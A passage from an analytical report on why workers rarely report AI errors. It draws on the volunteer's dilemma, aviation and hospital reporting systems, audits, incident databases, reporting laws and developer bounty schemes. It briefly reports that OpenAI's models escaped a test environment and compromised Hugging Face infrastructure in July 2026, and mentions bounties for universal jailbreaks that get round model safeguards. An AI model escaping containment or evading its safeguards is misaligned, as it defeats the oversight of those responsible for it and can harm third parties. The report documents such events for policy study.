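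The number of colleagues can matter here even if nobody imitates anyone. When many people have noticed the same fault, each can hope that somebody else will report it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Let *b* be what each person gains if the fault is repaired, *c* the cost of reporting it, and *N* the number of people who have noticed it. If all of them reason alike, they settle into a pattern where each stays silent with probability

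(c/b)^(1/(N − 1))

because at that level reporting and waiting are equally attractive. If a repair is worth ten times the cost of a report, this gives:

| People who noticed the fault | Chance that each reports it | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

The report rate falls sharply as use of the tool spreads, even though nobody has become more afraid or changed their opinion of the tool. The firm still learns of the fault nine times out of ten, so a low report rate does less harm when many people encounter the same error and one report is enough.

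The firm receives no reports if *c* is larger than *b*, however many people have noticed the fault. This is probably usual for errors that take a minute to fix.

### Complaints that do get out

Software developers, who use AI more than almost anyone, have complained about it publicly for years. This suggests that workers do not generally keep quiet about AI errors, because if they did, the public would hear mostly praise.

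Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The share who distrusted the accuracy of AI output rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, according to ITPro. In 2025, 33% trusted its accuracy, and 66% were frustrated by answers that were "almost right, but not quite" (ADTmag, 2026).

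In a wrong information cascade, people treat each other's use of a tool as evidence that it is good, so distrust should not rise as use rises. These developers evidently formed their own opinions and shared them when asked. Their answers don't rule out pressure to adopt the tools, since people under pressure can use a tool they distrust.

Distrust may have eased since then. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 87% of respondents placed at least some trust in AI output, though 48% trusted it only when they could easily verify it. Stack Overflow compares this with 31% a year earlier, but the two surveys offered different answer options, and someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks now counts as trusting it. The share with a favourable view of AI tools is more comparable across years. It fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025 and was 62% in 2026.

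An anonymous survey also removes most of the reasons for silence, since nobody can retaliate against respondents or think less of them, and ticking a box takes seconds. Developers' frankness there suggests that many workers would talk about errors if it were safe and easy, but not that they do so at work. The survey aggregates opinions of AI without collecting the particular errors behind them, so its finding that 66% of developers get answers that are almost right isn't enough for anyone to repair a fault.

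Software managers may depend less on workers to report AI errors than managers elsewhere do. InfoQ notes that in Atlassian's survey of the software industry, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. If their estimates are right, these leaders see many errors themselves.

Workers can also make AI look worse than it is. In WRITER's survey, 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, and Fortune (2026) mentions that some had tampered with performance reviews to make AI seem less effective. WRITER's examples of sabotage include refusing to use AI and using unapproved tools, so most of the 29% may not have falsified anything. Still, a firm can't assume that every error report it collects is honest.

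Outsiders sometimes expose errors that nobody inside would have reported. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. Opposing lawyers had been unable to find the cases. Courts are unusually good at exposing errors because an opponent has a strong incentive to check every citation, whereas nobody has such an incentive to check an internal memo. Courts also see only the errors that the author did not catch. Court cases therefore count more against premise 5, that no other channel carries errors to someone who could act on them, than against premise 4.

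### Testing whether colleagues' use changes the report rate

None of the studies described here measured whether people report fewer of the errors they notice when more of their colleagues use the tool. Atlassian's experiment shows that colleagues' attitudes can put people at a disadvantage when they disclose using AI, and Chow et al.'s shows that visible use makes people more willing to ask for help, but neither experiment gave participants an error to report.

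A large firm could run the clean test outlined earlier with a tool it already has.

1. The firm plants known errors in some of the AI drafts that workers receive, choosing low-risk tasks and checking the finished work before it goes out.
2. It counts an error as noticed if the worker corrects it. People also rewrite sentences for reasons of style, so the firm tracks similar sentences without errors to see how often they change.
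3. A random half of the workers see how many people in their department used the tool that week. The other half see nothing. The firm runs this in departments where use is high, so that the figure is both true and impressive.
4. Every draft has a button for reporting errors, and the firm compares the share of noticed errors that each group reports.

The firm should also randomly vary whether reports carry the worker's name. If high use by colleagues reduces only named reports, workers are probably worried about what others will think of them. If it reduces anonymous reports just as much, workers may be assuming that somebody else will report the error. The firm could check this by telling some of them that nobody has reported it yet. If high use increases named reports, it is probably making people less embarrassed about using AI.

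The main practical difficulty is that workers rarely report errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the report rate from 2% to 1%, the firm would need about 2,300 noticed errors in each group. If workers notice 40% of planted errors, the firm would have to plant more than 11,000, and more if some workers contribute many of them. If the button were easy enough to use that the normal report rate rose to 20%, the firm could detect a fall to 10% with about 200 noticed errors in each group. But an easier button would also reduce the number of unreported errors, which the experiment is meant to explain.

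## Confidential reporting inside organisations: lessons from aviation and medicine

Firms that want to hear about AI errors can learn from aviation and medicine. A pilot who admits to a mistake can lose her licence, a bigger risk than most office workers take by admitting that they trusted an AI tool's mistake. Yet pilots and other aviation staff send more than 10,000 confidential safety reports to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, in a typical month. Hospitals also ask their staff for reports, but their safety systems miss about half of the harm that patients suffer, and possibly more.

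### From a pilot's mistake to a warning

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) exists because one airline did not know about a hazard that another had already discovered. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles airport in Virginia, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, a crew from a different airline had misunderstood the same approach at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

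The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon handed the reports to NASA, expecting people to report more freely to an agency that could not punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff handle each report.

1. Anyone may report an unsafe event or a hazard, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. The form takes about half an hour.
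2. Two NASA analysts screen the report within five working days and group it with any others about the same event. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify someone, and NASA destroys the original.
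4. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It can't order a repair. After an alert in 2023 about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.
5. Selected reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter prints extracts.

The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine a pilot who reported it to NASA within 10 days or suspend her licence. This protection applies only if the violation was accidental, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was her first in five years. The stamped strip proves that she filed in time.

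Reporting therefore protects a pilot who has accidentally broken a rule, while silence leaves her exposed. Since only the person who files gets the protection, she also gains nothing by waiting for a colleague to do it, which avoids the volunteer's dilemma. (The same incentive may colour her account. FAA guidance warns that some people report to minimise their own blame, though it says this is becoming less common.)

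A firm could similarly promise not to discipline anyone for relying on an AI tool if they report its error within ten days, even if the error has already reached a client. This would help workers who are afraid to report, but not the employee who corrected the invented policy before sending her message, because she did nothing wrong. She needs a quick way to report, since half an hour is far too long to spend on an error she fixed in one minute.

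### Why a count of reports is not an error rate

ASRS received 8,846 reports in February 2026 and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, prepared in 2025 to renew permission to use the reporting forms, estimates about 126,000 reports a year. About 85% of them arrive through airlines, which collect reports from their own staff and forward them electronically. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or $24 a report.

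The number of ASRS reports depends on how much people fly, how many of them know about the system and how willing they are to use it. Reports have risen about 25-fold from roughly 400 a month in the system's early days, but nobody thinks that flying has become 25 times more dangerous. They fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The FAA advises against using ASRS data to work out how common a problem is or whether it is growing, although the reports are very good at revealing that a problem exists. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

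Even people who run confidential reporting programmes can struggle to interpret a change in the number of reports. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) received 210 reports from its members in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that winter weather, better training or a drop in participation could explain the decline. A firm with a similar fall in AI error reports would also find it hard to tell whether there were fewer errors or less reporting.

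For the same reason, the large number of reports does not show that aviation catches a bigger share of its errors than medicine does. Measuring that share requires an independent count of the errors.

### What hospitals miss

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has made such a count twice. Reviewers looked for harm in the medical records of a national sample of Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, and then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had picked it up. The first results are in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* and the second in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

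| | Published in 2012 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting | Incident reporting and any other surveillance |
| Harm captured | 14% | 35% |
| Harm missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |

The second study counted more kinds of system than the first, so the rise from 14% to 35% does not mean that staff now report more than twice as much harm. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Much of the apparent progress may come from methods that don't depend on staff reports.

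Hospitals said that harm went unreported mainly because staff didn't recognise it as reportable, rather than because they were afraid. In the 2012 report, staff did not perceive 61% of all harm events as reportable, and another 25% were of a kind that they commonly reported but hadn't in that case. Later explanations were similar. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* says that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and couldn't distinguish another 20% from the patient's illness. Hospitals said that their systems should have caught only 8%. Hospitals might not know, or might not admit, that their nurses were afraid. But if their explanations are roughly right, giving staff immunity would lead them to report only a small part of the missing harm.

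Workers probably also leave some AI errors unreported because they don't see them as errors. A worker who deletes a policy the AI tool invented may think of it as ordinary editing, much as hospital staff thought of some harm as a normal side effect of treatment. HHS OIG wants federal agencies to agree on common definitions of harm. A firm could similarly tell its staff that any false statement from the tool counts as an error, even if they correct it, and give a few examples.

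### Better-led units recorded more errors

In the 1990s the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals, where trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors. They read charts daily, visited the units and collected confidential reports. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises the results, which Edmondson published in 1996. Recorded errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days and were higher in units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly. The rank correlation between recorded error rates and the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

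Good managers were unlikely to have caused more errors, so Edmondson concluded that their staff were more willing to reveal them. Three other findings support this conclusion.

- For errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For those that chart review also found, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant.
- Bad reactions to drugs that did not involve human error showed no relation to how staff rated their unit or its manager.
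- A second researcher, who had not seen the error counts, ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. Apart from one unit, the ranking closely matched the number of recorded errors.

With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that came to light. But the conclusion doesn't depend on precise correlations. If willingness to report varies this much between teams, a low error count may come from a careful team or one that is afraid to report. The differences appeared even between wards of the same hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse in one of the more punitive units says that after a mistake she felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad."

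Suppose two departments in a firm use the same AI tool equally often, but one reports 30 errors a month and the other reports 3. A manager who praises the second department for its accuracy may be rewarding it for not reporting errors, and the first department will learn to report less. As with the two firms in the earlier example, the manager would have to check a random sample of the work to tell whether the second department makes fewer errors or only reports fewer.

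### Four channels for AI errors

A firm can collect evidence of AI errors in several ways, and each deals with some causes of silence better than others.

| Channel | Errors noticed | Noticed errors reported | Who sees the evidence | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-click flag | No change | More, because it takes seconds | Whoever receives the flags | Fear, and the wish to hide AI use |
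| Shared error log | More, because readers learn what to look for | More, if people see faults repaired | Everyone with access | Effort, and fear if entries carry names |
| Independent judgements before a meeting | Little change | More, because everyone has to answer | The team | Errors that people missed or forgot |
| Random audit | Auditors find some that users missed | No change | Whoever receives the results | Every reason users have for staying silent |

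Evidence on how confidential reporting works for AI comes largely from medicine, where many doctors now use AI scribes, tools that listen to an appointment and draft the notes. Hospital leaders still know little about how often AI goes wrong. Pennic (2026) reports a survey by the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI of 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance at hospitals. In the past year, 31% had encountered an incorrect or misleading AI output. 9% confirmed that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, and 35% were unsure whether one had.

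**One-click flags** are the obvious remedy for errors that are easier to fix than to report. Even a click may be too much for most people, since the Google developers mentioned earlier rated only about 0.6% of turns. A button inside the tool can also record automatically that AI was involved. A general incident reporting system can collect hundreds of thousands of reports a year and still provide little information about AI. Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, analysed 326,672 event reports from Pennsylvania, but the state's Patient Safety Authority (2025), which runs the reporting system, had earlier found very few reports that described AI as a cause. It suggested that reporters may not know that a device uses AI, or may not mention it.

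Screening could address the usual objection to easy reporting, that trivial reports will bury the serious ones. If a button raised the report rate from 2% to 40% at the firm whose workers notice 400 errors a week, the firm would get 160 genuine reports a week. If 29% of all flags were false alarms, as they were among the managers that Wiles and colleagues tested, it would get about 225 flags. Screening them at two minutes each would take seven and a half hours a week, which is manageable for a firm of 1,000 people.

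ASRS handles far more reports by screening every one but analysing only some in depth. Fewer than 20% of reports enter its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. AI could do some of the sorting, but its analysis would have the same gaps as the reports. *Beyond the report*, a study that used AI to analyse 400 incident reports from a maternity service, warns that such analysis amplifies existing patterns of omission.

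Shared error logs let people learn from errors they haven't encountered themselves. If someone logs that an AI tool lists parental leave as 14 weeks instead of 12, colleagues can recognise a mistake that previously looked right to them. A log is therefore one of the few remedies for errors that everyone tends to miss, although someone has to find each error first.

*From model failure to system harm* proposes that reports of AI incidents in healthcare include the product and its version, the output, what the user did next, the outcome, whether the fault recurred and, where possible, how often people used the tool. A firm that knows how often people used the tool could calculate the rate of reported errors. Few people would fill in such a form for a minor error like a wrong date, so a firm could let users flag errors with a single click and ask for the other details only when a fault looks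 serious or keeps recurring.

Reports that nobody acts on are a more serious problem than trivial reports. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured harm events for which HHS OIG had enough information, and made improvements after 11. Hospitals reported only 5 of the 15 captured events that they had to report to outside authorities. In *Learning from patient safety incidents*, nurses in a recovery unit described their old reporting system as a closed loop between the reporter and management. They received little feedback and wanted a place where all staff could discuss incidents.

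A log that shows what happened to each report can prevent this, but it also exposes inaction. If the parental-leave error stays open for six months, readers will reasonably conclude that reporting is pointless. In August 2026, ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors and near misses from healthcare providers across the United States, and it promises to share its findings with each person who submits a report.

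**Independent judgements** most directly counter the pressure to agree with the majority. Before a team discusses a tool, each member writes down whether it has given them anything false and whether they would trust it with client work. The manager then reads out the answers without names. Nobody can copy a colleague's answer, and staying silent is no longer the easiest option because a blank form is noticeable.

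Asking staff directly can reveal many failures. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, which reports a trial of an AI scribe at an outpatient service, found that 47% of staff who answered a survey said the tool had made things up, including medications, drug allergies, blood pressure readings and patients' living arrangements. A fifth of those who had seen such inventions said they happened frequently. The contrast with Pennsylvania's few reports suggests that some people who would never file an incident report will answer a question, although the places, tools and thresholds differ. Survey answers are less useful for fixing the tool, because someone who remembers that it invented an allergy may not remember when, or what she had asked.

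### Auditing AI-assisted work

Of the four channels, only a random audit can estimate how often the tool errs, because the other three depend on what users notice.

Suppose the firm of 1,000 workers, which produces 20,000 AI outputs a week, checks 200 of them at random. After four weeks it has checked 800 outputs containing about 40 errors. If the auditor found them all, the firm could say with 95% confidence that the tool errs in roughly 3.5% to 6.5% of outputs. It could not estimate this rate from the eight voluntary reports it receives each week.

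An auditor won't find them all. If she caught only 42%, as the managers reviewing an AI tool's work did, she would find 17 errors and put the rate at 2%. A second auditor who checks the same outputs separately can reveal the shortfall. If he also finds 17, and 7 of them are the same, he has caught about 41% of the errors she found. If he catches the same share of all errors, the total is about 17 / 0.41 = 41. This is probably still an underestimate, because both auditors are likely to miss the same plausible inventions.

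Some medical organisations have run audits of this kind by asking doctors to review AI notes of their own appointments. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They looked for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated how much harm each error could have done if left uncorrected. Because they rated drafts, they could record errors that a review of finished notes would miss.

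Another medical group had its clinicians check random notes and report what they found. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* concludes that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent, but that clinicians still had to check every note before submitting it. Self-audits like this raise the notice rate for the sampled notes, and the doctor who was in the room is well placed to spot an invented symptom. But she has to admit to the errors, and she may miss an omission if she has also forgotten the missing detail. If colleagues can see that everyone takes part, the audit might also make checking look normal, which worked best in Biswas's simulation.

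Finding errors that workers have corrected is more intrusive, because the firm has to compare AI drafts with the versions people sent. Staff could reasonably see this as surveillance. A manager with access to every draft can also tell who relies on AI most, who checks least and who is slow. Workers who expect the manager to use that information may switch to tools the firm can't monitor.

One possible lesson from ASRS is to separate the people who read the evidence from those who can punish. NASA bars its ASRS analysts from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organisations. A firm could likewise give the drafts to someone outside the workers' chain of command, who removes the names and reports only on the tool. The firm would also have to promise not to use the results in performance reviews, and keep that promise for years. When NASA asked for public comments on its reporting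 systems in 2025, one commenter warned that automated processing would probably harm aviation safety if it could not guarantee anonymity.

In a team of four, removing names won't hide who wrote a message about a particular contract. To keep its reporters anonymous, a small firm would need to send its reports to an outside body that mixes them with other firms' reports, as NASA does for the airlines.

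## Public incident reports and flaw disclosure for AI models

An outside body that pools AI errors from many firms is useful only if it accepts ordinary ones. To see whether the existing public channels do, suppose that an accountant asks an AI assistant to summarise her firm's quarterly results. Revenue grew by 9%, but the assistant writes 12%. The error could then turn out in any of these ways:

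- **The drafting case.** She notices the figure and corrects it before anybody else reads the report.
- **The board case.** She misses it, but a director questions it at a meeting, and the firm corrects the report the next day.
- **The bank case.** Nobody notices. The firm sends the report to a bank, which lends more than it otherwise would have, and a newspaper covers the dispute that follows.

The assistant made the same mistake each time. The drafting case is the real test of premise 5, that the errors workers notice have no other way of reaching someone who could act on them.

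### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database relies mostly on news stories because of its entry rules. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to check whether there was a specific event, an AI system was involved, the system helped to cause the harm, there was real harm or a credible near miss, and the evidence is adequate.

The drafting case fails because nobody was harmed. The guide normally excludes hallucinations that stay in private drafting and have no consequential use.

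The board case is closer to qualifying. Harm need not be severe, and the guide says even a corrected filing may qualify. A near miss can also count if someone outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a customer from paying a fraudster who used a cloned voice. But editors need a source the public can read, and firms rarely publish what was said at board meetings. Editors can accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. To provide such a post, the accountant would have to announce her firm's mistake in public.

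Only the bank case would clearly qualify for inclusion. It resembles one of the guide's examples, an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors.

Whether an error enters the database therefore depends on what people did after it occurred, so inclusion is weak evidence about the tool. The database mostly collects errors that users failed to catch, while the herding argument is about errors that users caught but did not share. A much larger database with the same inclusion rules would still miss those errors.

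*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of submissions to the database about risks that had not yet caused harm. The database now files these as "issues". It also has "variants", which are new incidents involving the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Variants could show that many firms had encountered the same fault, but each one still has to be a harmful event with a public source.

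The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Each report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and one incident can have many reports.

The other main collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it detects incidents in reputable international news outlets, using a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. This makes it quick and international, but it misses errors that these outlets don't report.

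News coverage depends partly on what interests journalists. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes and found that some themes' share of coverage grew while others' shrank or fluctuated. A theme's share could shrink because it caused less harm or because more newsworthy topics, such as deepfakes, displaced it. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared English-language coverage in six countries, and American outlets with different politics, and found that they differed in which AI risks they emphasised. A wrong growth figure in a medium-sized firm's accounts has little news value in any of these countries or outlets.

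### Legal duties to report

Reporting laws don't depend on a journalist's interest, but they apply only to much more serious harm.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate and take corrective action, while the authority has 7 days to take appropriate measures.

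According to the law firm Freshfields, a serious incident has to lead to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The bank's loss might conceivably count as serious harm to property. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. A general assistant that summarises company accounts would not normally be high-risk, though a system that banks use to score individual borrowers would be.

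The start date of the reporting duty is confusing because the EU amended the act in 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only part of Chapter III. The reporting duty is in Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, so it kept its original date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* also treats the duty as in force since then for AI in certain regulated products.

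However, the article that defines which systems are high-risk is postponed, so it is unclear how many providers the duty binds in practice before December 2027. Firms that use a high-risk system will have to tell its provider about serious incidents, but that requirement is postponed too. Until it applies, providers may not hear of some incidents they would have to report.

The model behind the accountant's assistant may fall under a different reporting duty. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch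 (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, note that OpenAI disclosed this to both the AI Office and the public, and argue that the law required a report in this case but might not in future ones. By late November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A regulator has the advantage over a database that it can demand answers, but the Hugging Face break-in was very different from an assistant getting a percentage wrong.

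American state laws set the bar higher still. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the two most relevant laws: California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 or 2 for some | National authorities, which notify the Commission |
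| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | The state |

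SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Members of the public can also report these incidents, but the accountant has none to report, even in the bank case.

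These laws give other users little information about reported incidents. Article 73 does not require authorities to publish the reports they receive, although the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance lists transparency as one of the aims of reporting. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymised annual summary.

These laws also do not protect the accountant if she speaks up about the figure. SB 53 protects developers' employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing critical safety risks. New York's act places its duties on developers and gives their customers' staff no special protection. EU whistleblower rules cover workers at any firm who report a breach of the AI Act, but an assistant writing 12% instead of 9% does not breach it. In all three places, she would depend on her employer's policy and ordinary employment law.

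### Telling the developer

In the drafting case, the developer is the most obvious party to tell. An incident report describes harm that has happened, whereas a flaw report describes a fault in a model, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. Flaw reports therefore don't have to meet the requirement of harm that kept the drafting case out of the incident databases.

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI models, based on how researchers report security flaws in software. They wanted a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and a way to share reports among developers, because different developers' models often make the same mistakes.

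The proposal suits researchers better than it suits the accountant. A useful report would explain how to reproduce the fault, but she saw it only once, in a conversation full of confidential accounts. She would have to recreate the conversation with invented figures and try several times, which could easily take an hour, whereas correcting the error took a minute. Legal protection from the developer would not help her much either, since she owes confidentiality to her employer.

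Payment could make it worth spending an hour to report a failure, but developers' bounty schemes mostly pay for other things. When OpenAI opened its scheme in 2023, it excluded problems with what its models write, including hallucinations, because these are rarely separate bugs that can be fixed directly. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards on many topics. Both rules make sense for a company with a limited budget. If OpenAI had paid even $5 for every invented fact, people could have claimed large sums by asking its models obscure questions.

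Only the feedback button and the usage logs are likely to pick up the drafting case. Clicking the button takes a second and usually sends the developer the conversation too. Even without a click, the logs may show that the user asked for the figure again or told the assistant it was wrong. If she instead changed 12% to 9% in her word processor, the logs show only a request that the assistant apparently fulfilled. Many business contracts also restrict what the developer may do with customers' conversations, and some prevent it from keeping them.

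Developers can still see patterns of error that nobody else can, because they receive signals from every customer. Suppose the assistant makes a particular error in one finance summary out of 10,000, and 1,000 firms each produce 1,000 summaries a week. Each firm would encounter the error about once every ten weeks. If workers notice 40% of these errors and report 2% of those they notice, as in the earlier example, a single firm would record the error about once in 24 years. If all the firms' reports went to the developer, it would receive about 40 a year. Even if workers at one firm reported every error they noticed, the firm would record only about two a year, too few to reveal the pattern.

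The developer also knows how many summaries its model wrote, so it can turn a count of reports into a rate.

Little evidence of model failures becomes public. Anthropic explained what had gone wrong with Claude Code after users complained, and Google's researchers published ratings from an internal tool, but both disclosures were voluntary. A developer that published its errors by task and model version would give buyers very useful evidence, but it would probably look worse than a competitor that published nothing.

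| Channel | Does it reach the drafting case? | Speed | Independence from developers | Can other users see it? | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | No | Waits for a public source | High | Yes | Nobody has to respond |
| Legal reports | No | Days | Regulators are independent, but developers write the reports | Rarely | Strong |
| Flaw reports and bounties | Only if the fault recurs and the scheme accepts it | Varies | Low if the developer runs the scheme | Sometimes | Up to the developer |
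| Feedback buttons and logs | Often | Immediate | None | No | Up to the developer |

The only reporting channel that accepts small errors is private, so other users can't see those reports. Premise 5 is therefore wrong about developers, who could act on what their customers send them. It is close to right about other workers and firms, who learn of an error caught in drafting only if the developer or the person who caught it tells them.

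### What happened when reports outran repairs

Letting people report any error in public is an obvious remedy, but recent experience in software security shows that it can cause problems.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its models to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of the flaws to the people who maintain open-source programs, many of them volunteers, and lists them in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck analysed the ledger as of 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives his counts:

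| | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings claimed | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| – marked as fixed | 217 |

Excluding duplicates and withdrawals, about 4% of the flaws in the ledger were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that since early September, total findings had grown by 11,813 and fixed findings by 15.

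Checking candidate flaws became a bottleneck before fixing them did. In October, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its models had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The company then began offering scans to maintainers willing to check the results themselves. According to Poireault, it had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports for curl, a widely used data-transfer program. The maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed 6 as low in severity and not yet assessed the other 9.

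The true number of fixes is probably higher than 217. VulnCheck acknowledges that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in large batches, and found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that some of the criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without any entry in the ledger. Even so, the maintainers of curl had to read 19 reports of flaws that did not exist.

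Errors in AI output would be harder to fix than flaws in code. A maintainer can often fix a security flaw for everyone by changing a few lines, but an AI developer usually can't remove one invented figure from a model this way. The developer can train the next version to invent fewer figures, or have the assistant check its sums against the spreadsheet, but neither closes a particular report.

### Where to set the bar

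The first argument for a high reporting threshold is that reports take time to read. If a public channel received 10 million reports a year and each took two minutes to screen, screening alone would require about 185 full-time staff. Most reports would describe familiar errors, and a regulator who spent the day reading about wrong percentages might miss a report about a medical device. AI could do much of the screening, but people would probably still need to check its results, as they had to confirm the flaws that Glasswing's models were good at finding.

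There is another reason to set a high threshold for mandatory reporting. A provider that risks a penalty for every unreported error may report everything, or avoid looking for errors so that it has none to report. A low threshold would also require customers to hand over confidential drafts. Reports also name companies, sometimes based on one person's account. Atherton and McGregor warn against setting the threshold so high that only severe injuries count, or so low that every defect becomes an incident.

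However, a high reporting threshold delays learning until somebody gets hurt. The crew that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles had no accident to report, but their experience was more useful than the investigation of the crash there six weeks later. Serious incidents are also too rare to show what most buyers want to know, which is which everyday tasks a tool does badly. Because an information cascade rests on so little evidence, one credible public report could be enough to make people rely on their own experience again.

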